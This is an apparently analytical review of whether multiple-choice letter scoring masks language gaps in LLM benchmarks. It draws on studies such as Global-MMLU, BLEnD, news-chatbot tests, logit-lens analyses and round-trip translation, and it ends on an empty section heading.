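A very small model with a reference answer graded better than a very large model without one. In 85% of cases where multiple choice disagreed with the rule-based check, the model had picked the right option but couldn't produce a correct answer on its own.

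For questions with answers in ordinary language, two of the researchers graded about 800 responses each from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Recent models that graded with a reference answer agreed with the human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other. Models that graded without one agreed less with the humans, and multiple-choice scores agreed least. The human graders also relied on the reference answers, so an error in a reference could mislead both them and the models.

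The ranking of 17 models changed when they had to answer freely instead of choosing from printed options. On MMLU-Pro, R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B dropped considerably, while GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up. The models that moved up are small, cheap members of their families, and we'd expect such models to drop if options mainly helped weak models. Chandak and colleagues suggest that companies tune these models for conversation, where nobody supplies a list of answers.

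### Questions that make no sense without their options

A question such as "Which of the following is true?" can't be answered properly without its options, however good the grader is. Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options from all 2,576 questions, including one that asks for "the true statement" about a child's molar. Mean accuracy fell by 35.6 points on MedMCQA, which mostly asks for single facts, and by 28.7 and 28.4 points on the two tests that describe a patient. Questions that depend on their options could account for some of that difference.

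Such questions exaggerate the benefit of options, but they shrink the free-form gap between models because every model fails them. If a fifth of the questions are unanswerable, a 15-point gap on the rest becomes a 12-point gap overall. This may be why the larger models' lead on MedMCQA grew only from 10.8 to 11.8 points when the options were removed. Of the two tests with patient descriptions, MedQA-USMLE showed a larger increase than expected from guessing, from 8.8 to about 14 points instead of 11.7. MedBullets showed a smaller increase than expected, from 13.4 to 15.4 points, but this result is less certain because the test has only 303 questions.

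One remedy is to remove the options only from questions that a reader could answer without them, as Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) did in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*. They searched for such questions automatically by their wording. One that passed describes a woman with heavy periods, fatigue and a pelvic tumor, and asks what laboratory results and diagnosis to expect. A reader could work out the expected answer, anemia and uterine myomas, without seeing the options.

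The best of the 21 models Lasik and colleagues tested, Qwen3.5-122B, answered 63.1% of the filtered questions correctly, averaged over seven sets of exams. It averaged 75.1% on the complete exams with five options, but those include many other questions, so the difference doesn't measure how much the options helped. The drops of 28.4 and 31 points that they emphasize don't measure this either, because they come from other changes, such as replacing the correct option with "none of the answers is correct".

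The filter did not catch every bad question. Medical experts who checked a sample of answers rejected the question itself in 167 of 1,200 annotations. In other cases, a model answered a reasonable reading of the question that the original options would have ruled out. The experts tended to accept these answers, while model judges usually rejected them. Overall, though, the main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was more lenient than the experts. It accepted 270 of 743 answers, and the experts accepted 220. Its agreement with them was 0.649 on Cohen's κ, a measure similar to Scott's π.

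Chandak and colleagues filtered more strictly. They first used a model to discard MMLU-Pro questions that needed their options, which left about 5,500 of 12,000. Two people then examined 800 of these and kept 493 that both considered specific enough and limited to one correct answer. They also kept 126 of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond. Accuracy on those 126 still dropped by more than 20% without options, and the best models scored 60%. If a model with that score guessed among four options on the remaining questions, it would reach only 70%, while the reported drop implies at least 75% with options. The objection therefore explains part of the fall in other studies, but accuracy still falls on questions that people have checked. The filtering also makes the test narrower, with far fewer questions on law, psychology and history.

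Even a clear question may not show how detailed the answer should be. In an example from Wen and colleagues, the question is "When were the Azores discovered?" and the reference answer is "Around 1427". The pruned model wrote "the 15th century" and got no credit, though it picked the right date from the options. On EgoSchema, one of the video tests, Gemini scored 80.6% with options but 22.6% when a Claude model graded its open answers. Matching those same answers to the nearest option gave 73.9%, so most of the drop on EgoSchema came from how strictly the judge compared the answers with the reference.

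### From weaker models to weaker languages

The advantage weaker models get from guessing also applies to languages a model handles less well, and some accidental cues in the options should help there too. The longest option in English will usually be the longest in Swahili, and an option without a unit will still lack one after translation. A model can use these cues even if it understands the question poorly.

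Recognition is harder to predict. A model has to read the Swahili options to recognize an answer in Swahili, and recognition can fail along with recall, as it does in the small Qwen models. But a strong model may have learned the fact in English and lack only the Swahili word, which the options supply. It could then gain more from the options than a weak model that never learned the fact.

The pruning study gives weak evidence that printed options help weaker models more. Of the questions Qwen3-8B answered correctly in both formats before pruning, the pruned model could answer 12% in English and 50% in Bengali only when given the options. But pruning does more damage in some languages than in others, so an intact model might not show the same difference.

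## What happens when the same questions are asked in both formats in many languages?

To see whether letter scoring hides part of a language gap, we need one model to answer the same questions in several languages, with and without four answer options. If lucky guesses were the only difference between the formats, removing the options would make the gap a third larger. If the gap grows by more than that, either the options were helping the weaker languages in some other way, or the scoring of free-form answers was stricter for those languages.

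### Forty-two languages, with and without options

Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2025) came close to this design in *On the Consistency of Multilingual Context Utilization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, which studies how much it matters when a chatbot searches for a passage and answers from it, but the passage is not in the language of the question. They tested four small open models from 2024 (Aya-Expanse-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B) on Global-MMLU in all 42 languages. In one format, the model received the question with four options and had to return a letter. In the other, it received only the question, and its answer counted as correct if it contained the whole reference answer as a string. The instructions were in the language of the question and, in the free-form test, asked for a reply in that language.

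The researchers kept only the 4,136 of 14,042 questions for which a search of Wikipedia in the 42 languages found at least one passage containing the reference answer. This probably made the free-form test fairer by removing questions with answers like "both of the above," which rarely appear in an encyclopedia, and keeping more of those answered by names and numbers, which often do. In the example they give, a reader can name Marduk as the god who supplanted Enlil, the earlier supreme god of Mesopotamia, without seeing any options.

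Qi and colleagues then gave the models a passage containing the answer, either in the language of the question or in another language. The table shows average accuracy across the 42 languages, in percent. The last column shows answers that were correct but in the language of the passage instead of the question.

| Model | Letters, passage in same language | Letters, passage in another language | Free-form, passage in same language | Free-form, passage in another language | Free-form, correct but in the wrong language |
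|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya | 54.8 | 54.8 | 51.4 | 32.1 | 9.6 |
| Llama | 45.1 | 45.5 | 39.0 | 23.5 | 5.8 |
| Gemma | 65.8 | 66.1 | 51.5 | 37.0 | 5.9 |
| Qwen | 58.3 | 56.9 | 47.6 | 30.3 | 6.1 |

The language of the passage hardly mattered when models answered with option letters, but a passage in another language lowered their scores by 14 to 19 points when they wrote free-form answers. Someone who ran only the letter test would have concluded that these models work equally well from passages in another language.

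Answers in the wrong language account for part of the loss, and they aren't limited to languages the models handle poorly. When Aya had an English question and a foreign passage, it answered correctly in English 32.7% of the time and correctly in the passage's language another 30.8%. With an English passage, it scored 70.4%. Even if we count every correct answer in the wrong language, the average scores for foreign passages remain about 9 to 11 points below those for passages in the same language as the question.

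The way the passages were chosen may explain some of the remaining difference. A passage in the question's own language contains the reference answer word for word, so a model can be marked correct by copying it. If the passage is in another language, the model has to translate and may choose different words. Qi and colleagues looked at 40 such misses on another dataset, and most were correct answers that didn't match the reference exactly. The comparison also uses different sets of questions, because the search found a suitable Yoruba passage for only 389 questions, compared with 2,588 for English.

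### The language gap in each format

A language gap depends on the language of the question, so we can calculate it from the scores Qi and colleagues report for the same questions without any passage. Their passage experiment varies the language of the passage instead.

The language gap sometimes differs greatly between formats. With option letters, Gemma scored 80.5% in English and 80.4% in French, a gap of only 0.1 points. With free-form answers, it scored 54.4% in English and 39.5% in French, a gap of 14.9 points. Guessing alone can't explain so large a difference between the formats.

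French is not typical, though. If we subtract the average score of the other 41 languages from the English score, Aya's gap falls from 24.3 points with letters to 21.7 with free-form answers, and Llama's falls from 32.9 to 29.0. Gemma's rises slightly, from 19.9 to 20.5, as does Qwen's, from 30.9 to 32.2. No gap grows by anywhere near the one-third that guessing predicts, so on these averages letter scoring does not hide a language gap.

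But the averages combine two opposite changes. We can split the 41 languages by how many questions had a suitable passage in each language, which is a rough guide to how much text exists in it. The 20 languages with more coverage include most of the large European languages, as well as Japanese, Indonesian, Korean, Chinese, Vietnamese, Turkish, Malay and Arabic. The other 21 range from Persian, Greek and Hebrew to Somali, Shona and Yoruba.

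| English score minus the group's average, in points | 20 better-covered languages, letters | 20 better-covered languages, free-form | 21 other languages, letters | 21 other languages, free-form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya | 8.9 | 13.0 | 38.9 | 30.0 |
| Llama | 21.6 | 24.6 | 43.6 | 33.1 |
| Gemma | 8.5 | 14.7 | 30.7 | 25.9 |
| Qwen | 12.7 | 24.3 | 48.4 | 39.6 |

When the models had to write the answer, the gap widened for all four in the better-covered languages and narrowed for all four in the other languages. With 4,136 questions, the sampling error on a single score is about ±1.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain either pattern.

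Guessing explains some of the widening. If it were the only cause, the free-form gaps in the better-covered languages would be 11.8 points for Aya, 28.8 for Llama, 11.3 for Gemma and 17.0 for Qwen. Aya's actual gap is only slightly larger than predicted, and Llama's is smaller. Gemma's and Qwen's are clearly larger than predicted, though some of the excess may come from correct answers that the string match rejected.

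### Why the gap narrows in the other languages

Removing the options lowered the English scores by 21 to 26 points. Aya's average in the 21 less-covered languages fell less, from 31.3% with option letters to 17.9% with written answers. The gap narrowed because the English scores started higher and could drop by more. A drop as large as the one in English would have left Aya with about 9% in the less-covered languages.

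The letter scores in these languages are also hard to interpret because many are at or below chance. Aya scored 3.2% in Amharic and 7.1% in Sinhala, far below what random letters would score, so format failures must have widened its measured gap between languages when it answered with letters.

Something similar may have happened in Portuguese, a language with plenty of text. With letters, Llama scored only 35.1% in Portuguese, against 57.5% in Spanish. With free-form answers, it scored slightly higher in Portuguese, at 27.3% against 25.7%, so weaker Portuguese is unlikely to explain the large difference with letters. Llama's gap between English and Portuguese was 34.6 points with letters and 21.2 with free-form answers.

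Some free-form scores are surprisingly high. Qwen scored 26.7% in Yoruba without options and 17.0% with them. One likely reason is that names and numbers often look the same in Yoruba as in English, so a model can match the reference answer without writing any Yoruba. The averages by script fit this explanation. In eight languages that use the Latin alphabet (Hausa, Swahili, Igbo, Chichewa, Malagasy, Somali, Shona and Yoruba), Qwen averaged 22.2% with option letters and 20.3% in free-form answers. In five that don't (Amharic, Bengali, Nepali, Sinhala and Telugu), it averaged 27.2% with option letters and 9.2% in free-form answers.

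The two groups of languages still need to be separated when gaps are measured as ratios instead of points. Across all 41 languages, Qwen's average was 62% of its English score with letters and 43% in free-form answers. Correcting the letter scores for guessing lowers the 62% to 45%, which removes almost all of the apparent increase in inequality. In the 20 better-covered languages, the corrected figure is 78% with letters and the free-form figure is 57%, so inequality still increases after the correction.

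### The Korean outlier

The Korean results are the most striking in the study, but also the least trustworthy. With option letters, Aya scored 70.2% in English and 58.8% in Korean, a gap of 11.4 points. With free-form answers, it scored 47.9% and 12.4%, a gap of 35.5 points. Taken at face value, these results suggest that letter scoring hides a language gap.

Aya and Gemma did surprisingly poorly on free-form answers in Korean. Llama, a much smaller model, scored lower than both in Korean with option letters (39.3%, against 58.8% for Aya and 66.7% for Gemma) but higher than both with free-form answers (18.8%, against 12.4% for Aya and 13.2% for Gemma). Llama's gap between English and Korean hardly changed between formats, from 30.4 points to 29.7.

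Even when given a Korean passage containing the answer, so that it only had to copy a few words, Aya scored 25.7% in Korean, compared with 68.3% in Japanese under the same conditions. Gemma scored 20.4% in Korean and 67.5% in Japanese. Llama and Qwen both scored about 44% in Korean. This pattern suggests that Aya and Gemma either wrote their Korean answers in a form the string match missed or answered in another language. Either problem would inflate the free-form gap without showing how much the models know in Korean.

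Without Korean, the gap in the remaining 19 better-covered languages still grows, from 8.8 points to 11.8 for Aya and from 8.2 to 13.3 for Gemma. Aya's increase is then almost exactly what we would expect from guessing.

These four models are small and old, and current models score far higher in many of these languages. The gap could widen less for a model that writes well in all of them.

### News questions for commercial chatbots

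*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* covers fewer languages but tests systems that the public uses. Each day for 14 days in February 2026, the researchers tested six chatbots with web search on questions based on that day's BBC reporting in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Each chatbot answered 25 five-option questions per language per day, for a total of 350 in each language.

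When answering by option letter, the chatbots averaged 91.3% in English, 90.0% in Turkish, 89.9% in Russian, 89.2% in Arabic and 88.9% in French. Only Hindi was far behind, at 79.3%. A reader could reasonably conclude from these scores that Arabic speakers get answers almost as good as those English speakers get.

To check how much the options had helped, the researchers then asked the chatbots one day's questions both with and without options on April 6, 2026. Some data for Gemini 3 Pro were missing, which left 850 pairs of answers. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and between 70.2% and 71.1% without them, depending on the grader. Correcting the 86.9% for guessing among five options gives 83.6%, so guessing explains only about 3 of the roughly 16 points lost when the options were removed.

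Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro graded the free-form answers. They accepted paraphrases and close rounding, and rejected replies that gave no answer. All three agreed on 805 of the 850 answers (Fleiss' κ = 0.915). Most of the disagreements concerned Russian and French answers that paraphrased the reference. This high agreement makes it unlikely that the choice of judge produced the 16-point drop. All three judges could still share mistakes, for instance in Hindi, and the researchers had not yet compared the judges with human graders.

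The drop varied by language. GPT-5 lost 32 points in Arabic, even according to the most lenient judge. Its average loss across all six languages was about 15 points, which implies an average of about 12 in the other five. On the February letter test, GPT-5 had scored 88.6% in English and 87.4% in Arabic. These results are not enough to conclude that a gap of one point with letters grows to 20 points or more without them.

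The Arabic result comes from only 25 questions, so each one is worth four points and the whole drop amounts to eight questions. For paired answers, the uncertainty depends on how many questions changed from right to wrong (b) and from wrong to right (c). With n questions, the standard error of the drop is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

If GPT-5 lost eight questions and gained none, the standard error is 9.3 points and the 95% interval is about 14 to 50 points. If it lost nine and gained one, the interval is about 11 to 53. The formula is only approximate with so few questions, but both intervals include GPT-5's average loss of 15 points.

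This drop was also the one that stood out among 34 combinations of chatbot and language. Suppose the options raised every chatbot's expected score by exactly 16.5 points in every language. Any one combination would still show a drop of 32 points or more by chance about 4% of the time, and the chance of seeing at least one such drop in 34 independent combinations would be roughly three in four. The combinations aren't really independent, because the chatbots answered the same questions, but one extreme result is still weak evidence. The result is a good reason to test Arabic with several hundred questions.

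Even a larger sample would not isolate the effect of language, because each BBC service publishes its own stories, so the questions differ between languages. BBC Hindi, for example, carries more local, transport and education stories, and the chatbots answered questions on these topics less accurately in every language.

The Hindi results show that letter scoring doesn't hide every kind of problem. All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, scoring an average of 12 points lower than in English even with options. The researchers trace much of this gap to search, because the chatbots often found English sources that covered the same topic but gave different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article said that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English sources said 10 to 12%. A chatbot that has found the wrong figure will pick the wrong letter. Options mainly remove the need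 to write an answer, which doesn't help much if the chatbot has read the wrong article.

The six chatbots ranked in the same order with and without options, whichever judge graded the answers. This is reassuring for someone choosing between them, but it is little help in measuring gaps between languages. If every chatbot lost 10 points in English and 30 in Arabic without options, their order would stay the same while the gap between the two languages grew by 20 points.

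### Everyday knowledge, where culture and language mix

Two related benchmarks have both a short-answer and a multiple-choice version. The older one, BLEnD (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024), asks about everyday life in 16 countries and regions, such as what snacks preschool children eat. Native speakers wrote the questions, and usually five people from each place answered them. A model's short answer counts as correct if it matches one of theirs after a program has removed accents and grammatical endings.

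The short-answer questions are available in English and in the local language, but the multiple-choice questions are only in English. The wrong options are answers that people in other countries gave to the same question, and the researchers hadn't yet translated them all. The multiple-choice version also leaves out questions that had no typical answer. Moving from Amharic short answers to multiple choice therefore changes the language and the selection of questions as well as the format.

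Myung and colleagues found that the two formats agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.98 across the 16 places between average scores on English short answers and average multiple-choice scores. But a correlation shows only that places with high scores in one format also have high scores in the other. If every multiple-choice score were 50 plus half the short-answer score, the correlation would be 1 even though the gaps between places would be half as large in multiple choice.

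Mixing culture and language causes another problem. The 16 models that Myung and colleagues tested averaged 79.2% on English questions about the United States and 12.2% on Amharic questions about Ethiopia. The 67-point difference reflects both how much the models know about life in Ethiopia and how well they handle Amharic. To isolate the effect of language, we have to compare scores on questions about Ethiopia in Amharic and in English.

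*SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) allows this comparison with newer models. The task was part of SemEval, a series of language-processing competitions, and extended BLEnD to 33 combinations of language and culture. The organizers ran GPT-4.1 and a Qwen3 model on both versions to give competitors reference scores. The table shows some of the models' scores on the newly collected questions, in percent.

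| Place and local language | GPT-4.1, short answers in local language | GPT-4.1, short answers in English | GPT-4.1, letters in English | Qwen3, short answers in local language | Qwen3, short answers in English | Qwen3, letters in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland (Irish) | 41.0 | 60.0 | 91.1 | 24.2 | 51.6 | 87.4 |
| Basque Country (Basque) | 46.0 | 53.6 | 93.2 | 31.4 | 47.6 | 91.1 |
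| Morocco (Arabic) | 31.2 | 43.4 | 84.9 | 28.8 | 36.0 | 78.5 |
| Sweden (Swedish) | 61.6 | 59.0 | 92.4 | 57.2 | 52.6 | 87.9 |
| Japan (Japanese) | 66.4 | 54.0 | 89.0 | 65.0 | 50.6 | 87.8 |
| France (French) | 78.6 | 67.4 | 97.4 | 71.6 | 59.8 | 96.4 |
| Australia (English) | – | 72.0 | 90.3 | – | 66.0 | 92.2 |

On short-answer questions about the same place, GPT-4.1 scored 19 points lower in Irish than in English, and Qwen3 scored 27 points lower. In French and Japanese, both models instead scored 11 to 14 points higher than in English. Myung and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2024, with models doing better in the local language for cultures with plenty of text online and better in English for those with little. Some of the French and Japanese advantage may come from the reference answers. Annotators wrote them in their own language and the organizers then had them translated, so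 an answer in English has to match a translation.

GPT-4.1 scored 91.1% on multiple-choice questions about Ireland, slightly higher than on those about Australia. All of these questions were in English, so the scores don't measure any gap between English and Irish.

Answer format greatly affects the gap between countries even when the language stays the same. In English, GPT-4.1 scored 5.4 points lower for Morocco than for Australia on multiple-choice questions, and 28.6 points lower on short answers. Qwen3's gap grew from 13.8 points to 30. Correcting for guessing would raise GPT-4.1's multiple-choice gap to only about 7 points. If a benchmark changed culture, language and format together, much of this difference would look like a language gap.

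GPT-4.1's scores for short answers about Australia in English and about Ireland in Irish differ by 31 points. The difference is 12 points when the questions about Ireland are in English, so the other 19 points appear only when they are in Irish.

Several things besides the format could make the short answers look worse. The multiple-choice version keeps only questions on which the annotators showed some agreement. Its wrong options come from other countries, so a model can succeed by recognizing which answers belong elsewhere, without knowing what people in Morocco usually do. Most of its scores are also close to the maximum, where differences between places tend to shrink. Short answers must match the annotators' words after some cleanup, which can be too strict a test. One competing team found that human graders rated its Persian answers 18 points higher than the automatic scoring did.

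### Turning a letter test into a written one

Researchers can also rewrite an existing multiple-choice test for free-form answers. *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026) does this with MedAraBench, a collection of medical exam questions originally written in Arabic, which the researchers translated into English with Google Translate. Translation errors therefore make the English questions harder and tend to narrow the gap, whereas errors in tests translated from English tend to widen it.

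When answering with option letters, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B scored 57.8% in English and 50.8% in Arabic, a gap of seven points. In the paper's main comparison, its Arabic score is 52.6%, which would make the gap about five points. Of the questions it answered correctly in English, the model got 29.6% wrong in Arabic, or about 17% of the whole test. To score 50.8% in Arabic, it must also have answered about 10% of the test correctly in Arabic but not in English. The seven-point gap is the difference between these two groups, and lucky guesses probably contribute to both.

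To create the written version, the researchers started with 4,989 test questions. They removed features that only make sense in a multiple-choice test, such as "all of the above", and used a language model to help rewrite the rest as standalone questions. Only 940 questions remained, fewer than one in five.

Such heavy filtering makes it risky to compare a free-form score on the 940 questions with a letter score on the full test. The questions that were kept may be easier or harder than the rest, and rewording them may have changed their meaning. A fair comparison would use the same 940 rewritten questions in both languages, once with their original options and once without.

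## Does the model not know the answer, or can it not write it?

A model asked to answer "Kiungo gani husukuma damu mwilini?" in its own words can fail for at least four reasons. It may never have learned which organ pumps blood. It may be able to answer in English but misread the Swahili question. It may identify the heart as the answer but fail to produce the word "moyo". Or it may write a correct answer in another language or script, as the models tested by Qi and colleagues did when they answered in the language of the passage. The factor g in the score model above covers the last two failures.

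A single wrong answer doesn't reveal which of these happened, but asking the same question in several formats can narrow it down.

| What went wrong | Letters, English question | Letters, Swahili question | Free-form answer in English to the Swahili question | Free-form answer in Swahili to the Swahili question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model never learned the fact | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
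| It misread the Swahili question | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| It couldn't produce the Swahili word | Right | Right, if it recognizes "moyo" | Right | Wrong |
| It answered in the wrong language or script | Right | Right | Right | Wrong, unless the scorer accepts it |

Letter scoring in Swahili detects missing facts and misread questions, but telling the two apart requires an English version of the test. It can't detect a tendency to answer in the wrong language, because "B" looks the same in English and Swahili. If the model can't produce a word, letter scoring detects the problem only when the model can't recognize the word either. Lucky guesses make all of these problems harder to distinguish.

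Misreading the question can by itself produce a large gap between languages when models answer with option letters. In *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) inserted a correct English translation of each question at the start of a model's reasoning. On multiple-choice science questions, this raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy in Swahili from 53.6% to 73.5%, not far below its 78.5% in English with the same insertion. On easy math problems, its Swahili accuracy rose from 29.3% to 88.0%.

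Kang and colleagues also took the model's answer from its reasoning instead of its final response, to see whether it lost correct answers while writing them up. This made almost no difference. But the answers were numbers and letters, which take little writing in any language, so we can't tell from this experiment how much writing contributes to the language gap on free-form answers.

### The translation barrier hypothesis

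A language model processes text through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B). For each token, every layer receives a long list of numbers and outputs an updated list. The model normally converts only the last layer's list into probabilities for the next token.

Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, propose that a model writing in most languages works in two steps. First, the middle layers determine the answer's meaning, in a form that depends little on the requested language. Then the last few layers turn that meaning into words of the target language. The paper's hypothesis is that failures in this second step account for much of the poor text models produce in many languages.

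To look for the two steps, Bafna and colleagues used the logit lens, a technique that a blogger writing as nostalgebraist described in 2020. It applies the model's final conversion to an earlier layer:

pᵢ = softmax(W × norm(hᵢ)).

Here hᵢ is the list of numbers after layer i, and norm rescales it. The matrix W gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The result is roughly what the model would write if it stopped at layer i. For example, when the task was to translate the Spanish word "lento" (slow) into Uzbek, a layer shortly before the end had the right meaning but not yet the right language, and gave "chậm", which is Vietnamese for "slow".

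The main test used 400 common words. Two models, Aya-23-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, translated them from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages, which makes 108 language pairs. A word counted as solved if any layer before the last gave a correct equivalent in any language except the source. If the model had solved a word but its final output was not an accepted translation, Bafna and colleagues counted a translation failure. The share of failures they attribute to translation is

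(words solved − words finally correct) / words finally wrong.

For example, if a model solved 300 of the 400 words but gave the right final answer for only 100, translation would account for 200 of its 300 failures, or 67%.

| Source language | Aya-23, share of failures due to translation | Llama-3.1, share of failures due to translation |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 71.6% | 68.0% |
| Hindi | 59.6% | 58.2% |
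| Telugu | 17.5% | 52.1% |

These figures are averages over the target languages. Translation caused more than half of the failures in 65% of the language pairs for Aya and 78% for Llama. The share of failures caused by translation was generally highest when the target was a low-resource language, and reached 91.1% for Llama from Spanish into Marathi. It was low when the target was English, where the model has little or no translating left to do.

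The source language mattered for a different reason. When translating from Telugu, Aya mostly failed to extract the word's meaning in the first place. It solved only 25.3% of the words at any layer, compared with 84.6% from Spanish.

The evidence for the two steps themselves is fairly good. In each model, over 90% of the words it finally got right had already appeared in another language at an earlier layer. English made up only 31% of the correct intermediate words in Aya and 49% in Llama, so the models weren't simply using English as the intermediate language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) used a different technique on a smaller Llama model and found a similar pattern, with language-specific features in the early and late layers and language-neutral ones in between.

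The size of the translation share is less certain, because the test for a solved word is much easier to pass than the test for a correct final answer. An intermediate word can match any accepted equivalent in dozens of languages, at any of several layers, while the final word has to match the list for one language. Those lists average 12.9 equivalents per word in Russian and 9.5 in Spanish, but 1.4 in Catalan and only one in Amharic. A model that writes a valid but unlisted Amharic synonym therefore fails, and the method counts the error as a translation failure. This may partly explain why Aya's highest share, 82.3%, was from Spanish into Catalan, even though the two languages are closely related.

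Bafna and colleagues also tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on four language pairs. It solved about as many words as the 8-billion-parameter model and gave more correct final answers, but translation still caused a large share of its failures.

### Finding a fact is harder than finding a word

A word-translation question already contains the meaning of the answer, but a factual question also requires the model to retrieve the answer, so the model can fail at that step too. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the logit lens to 2,862 facts in six languages, such as the main religion of Thailand. Llama-3.2-3B gave the correct answer in the target language only 21.3% of the time. In 21.7% of the errors, the correct English answer appeared in the middle layers, but the model failed to produce it in the target language. In the other 78.3%, the correct English answer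 never ranked first.

So most of these errors happened before translation. But all six languages have plenty of text, and translation might well account for a larger share of the errors in Yoruba or Amharic.

The model may have learned some of the facts it failed to retrieve. Lu and colleagues computed two general adjustments to the model's internal numbers, one that encourages recall and one that encourages translation, and applied them while it answered. Together they raised accuracy by 19 points on average, without teaching the model any new facts. The translation adjustment alone raised the share of correct English answers that the model translated into the target language from 39.6% to 67.7%.

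A model can know a fact and still answer inconsistently when asked in some languages. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, asked models each question many times. One question, taken from a Wikipedia page that exists only in Hindi, was when Kreeda Bharti was established. Gemini 2.5 Flash reliably gave the correct year, 1992, in Hindi. In other languages its answers varied but centered on roughly the right year, whereas a model with no access to the fact would have guessed far more widely. Trouble writing the language can't explain the variation, because a year is just four digits.

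Piratla and colleagues averaged up to ten responses per question. If the model lacked the knowledge in one language, averaging would not bring its answers in the two languages closer together. They estimate that unstable answers, not missing knowledge, explain the differences for about 90% of the free-form questions and 95% of the multiple-choice ones. Testing each question only once can therefore suggest that a model lacks knowledge when it would answer correctly on most attempts.

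### Understanding a language and writing it

*ChiKhaPo* (Chang and Bafna, 2025) directly compares how well models understand a language with how well they produce it, in far more languages than other benchmarks cover. In its simplest task, which covers 2,746 languages, a model translates single words into English to test understanding and out of English to test production. In other tasks, which cover up to 525 languages, the word appears in a sentence or the model translates whole sentences.

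The six open models tested generally scored higher on understanding than on production. The best predictors of a score included the direction of translation, whether the model officially supports the language, and how much text exists in that language. The models were older, with at most 13 billion parameters, and scored low in most languages.

Some of the production errors were answers in the wrong language, which a test answered with option letters would not have revealed. When the task was to translate "road" into Gane, an Indonesian language, one response was the English word "path". Another task was to translate a sentence into Kikuyu, and a model wrote it in Swahili, a related language with much more text online.

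The scoring favors understanding, though. The scoring program accepts English synonyms, so it accepts "disgusting" for the Dutch "smerig" even though the dictionary lists "dirty", "soiled" and "squalid". Most of the other languages have no comparable list, so a model that writes a valid synonym in one of them can be marked wrong. Chang and Bafna checked a few hundred responses by hand and found the program wrongly rejected only about 2%, which suggests synonyms don't explain the whole difference.

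In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) had five models read an article in one of 18 languages and always answer questions about it in English, so any gap must come from reading. When the article wasn't in English, the models' answers overlapped less with the reference answers, and the average score fell by 0.078, or about 17% of the English score. *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (2026) tested every combination of English, Spanish and Chinese for the instruction, the content and the response. Across 20 models, the language of the response made the most difference.

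Reading and writing ability both contribute to language gaps, and writing seems to matter more when a task requires it. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) supports this for translation, where a model's competence in the target language explains more of the translation quality than its competence in the source language does.

### Translating a text and back again

Longer texts show much larger differences between languages. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) had models translate 200 English texts through chains of four languages and back into English. One African chain ran from Swahili through Arabic and Hausa to Amharic. A model judge compared the final English text with the original and deducted points from 100: 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. Texts that scored at least 80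 passed. The table gives the pass rates, in percent, of some of the 22 model versions.

| Model | Well-resourced chains | Medium-resource chains | Low-resource chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.0 | 94.7 | 59.2 |
| GLM-5, with reasoning | 89.8 | 80.0 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, with reasoning | 89.5 | 82.0 | 28.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B, without reasoning | 89.0 | 81.3 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, without reasoning | 81.3 | 57.7 | 1.0 |
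| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 67.7 | 46.5 | 0.2 |

In the low-resource chains, 16 of the 22 versions passed less than 8% of the time. Only Gemini still passed more than a third of the time.

The chains make a single translation look worse than it is, because errors accumulate over five steps. If every step had the same independent chance of preserving the text, Gemini's 59.2% would correspond to 90% per step and Gemma's 32.0% to 80%. In practice, one weak language can make a whole chain fail. Gemma passed 60% of the time in the African chain but only 4% in the South American one, which includes Quechua and Guarani. We can't tell from a failed round trip whether the model wrote bad Quechua or misread good Quechua.

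Skorobogat and colleagues argue that option-letter benchmarks mostly measure factual knowledge. They compared the test scores of six versions of three open models with the versions' ratings on LMArena, a site where users vote on models' answers. Round-trip scores in seven widely used languages correlated closely with the ratings (a rank correlation of 0.94), while scores on the multiple-choice test INCLUDE did not (−0.26). This evidence is suggestive but weak, since there are only six data points and none of the seven languages is low-resource.

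In *MuG-Eval*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2025) found closer agreement between option-letter tests and a test of writing. They had two copies of a model work together in the target language. In one task, one copy asks up to 20 questions to identify a hidden word, and the other may answer only "yes," "no" or "maybe" in English. The pair fails if a question is in the wrong language. GPT-4o succeeded 72.6% of the time in high-resource languages and 44.8% in low-resource ones. For Qwen2.5-72B, the rates were 53.9% and 11.0%.

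Across eight models and 30 languages, scores on all of Song and colleagues' tasks correlated above 0.75 with scores on two letter tests, Global-MMLU and the reading test Belebele. This doesn't really contradict the LMArena result, because strong models in major languages do well on almost any test and weak models in minor languages do badly, so a comparison across both models and languages will produce a high correlation. Skorobogat and colleagues compared models of similar strength, which have much less of this shared variation. *MuG-Eval* also has a weakness, which is that a model might understand its own faulty Swahili better than a Swahili speaker would.

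### A gap that remains without writing

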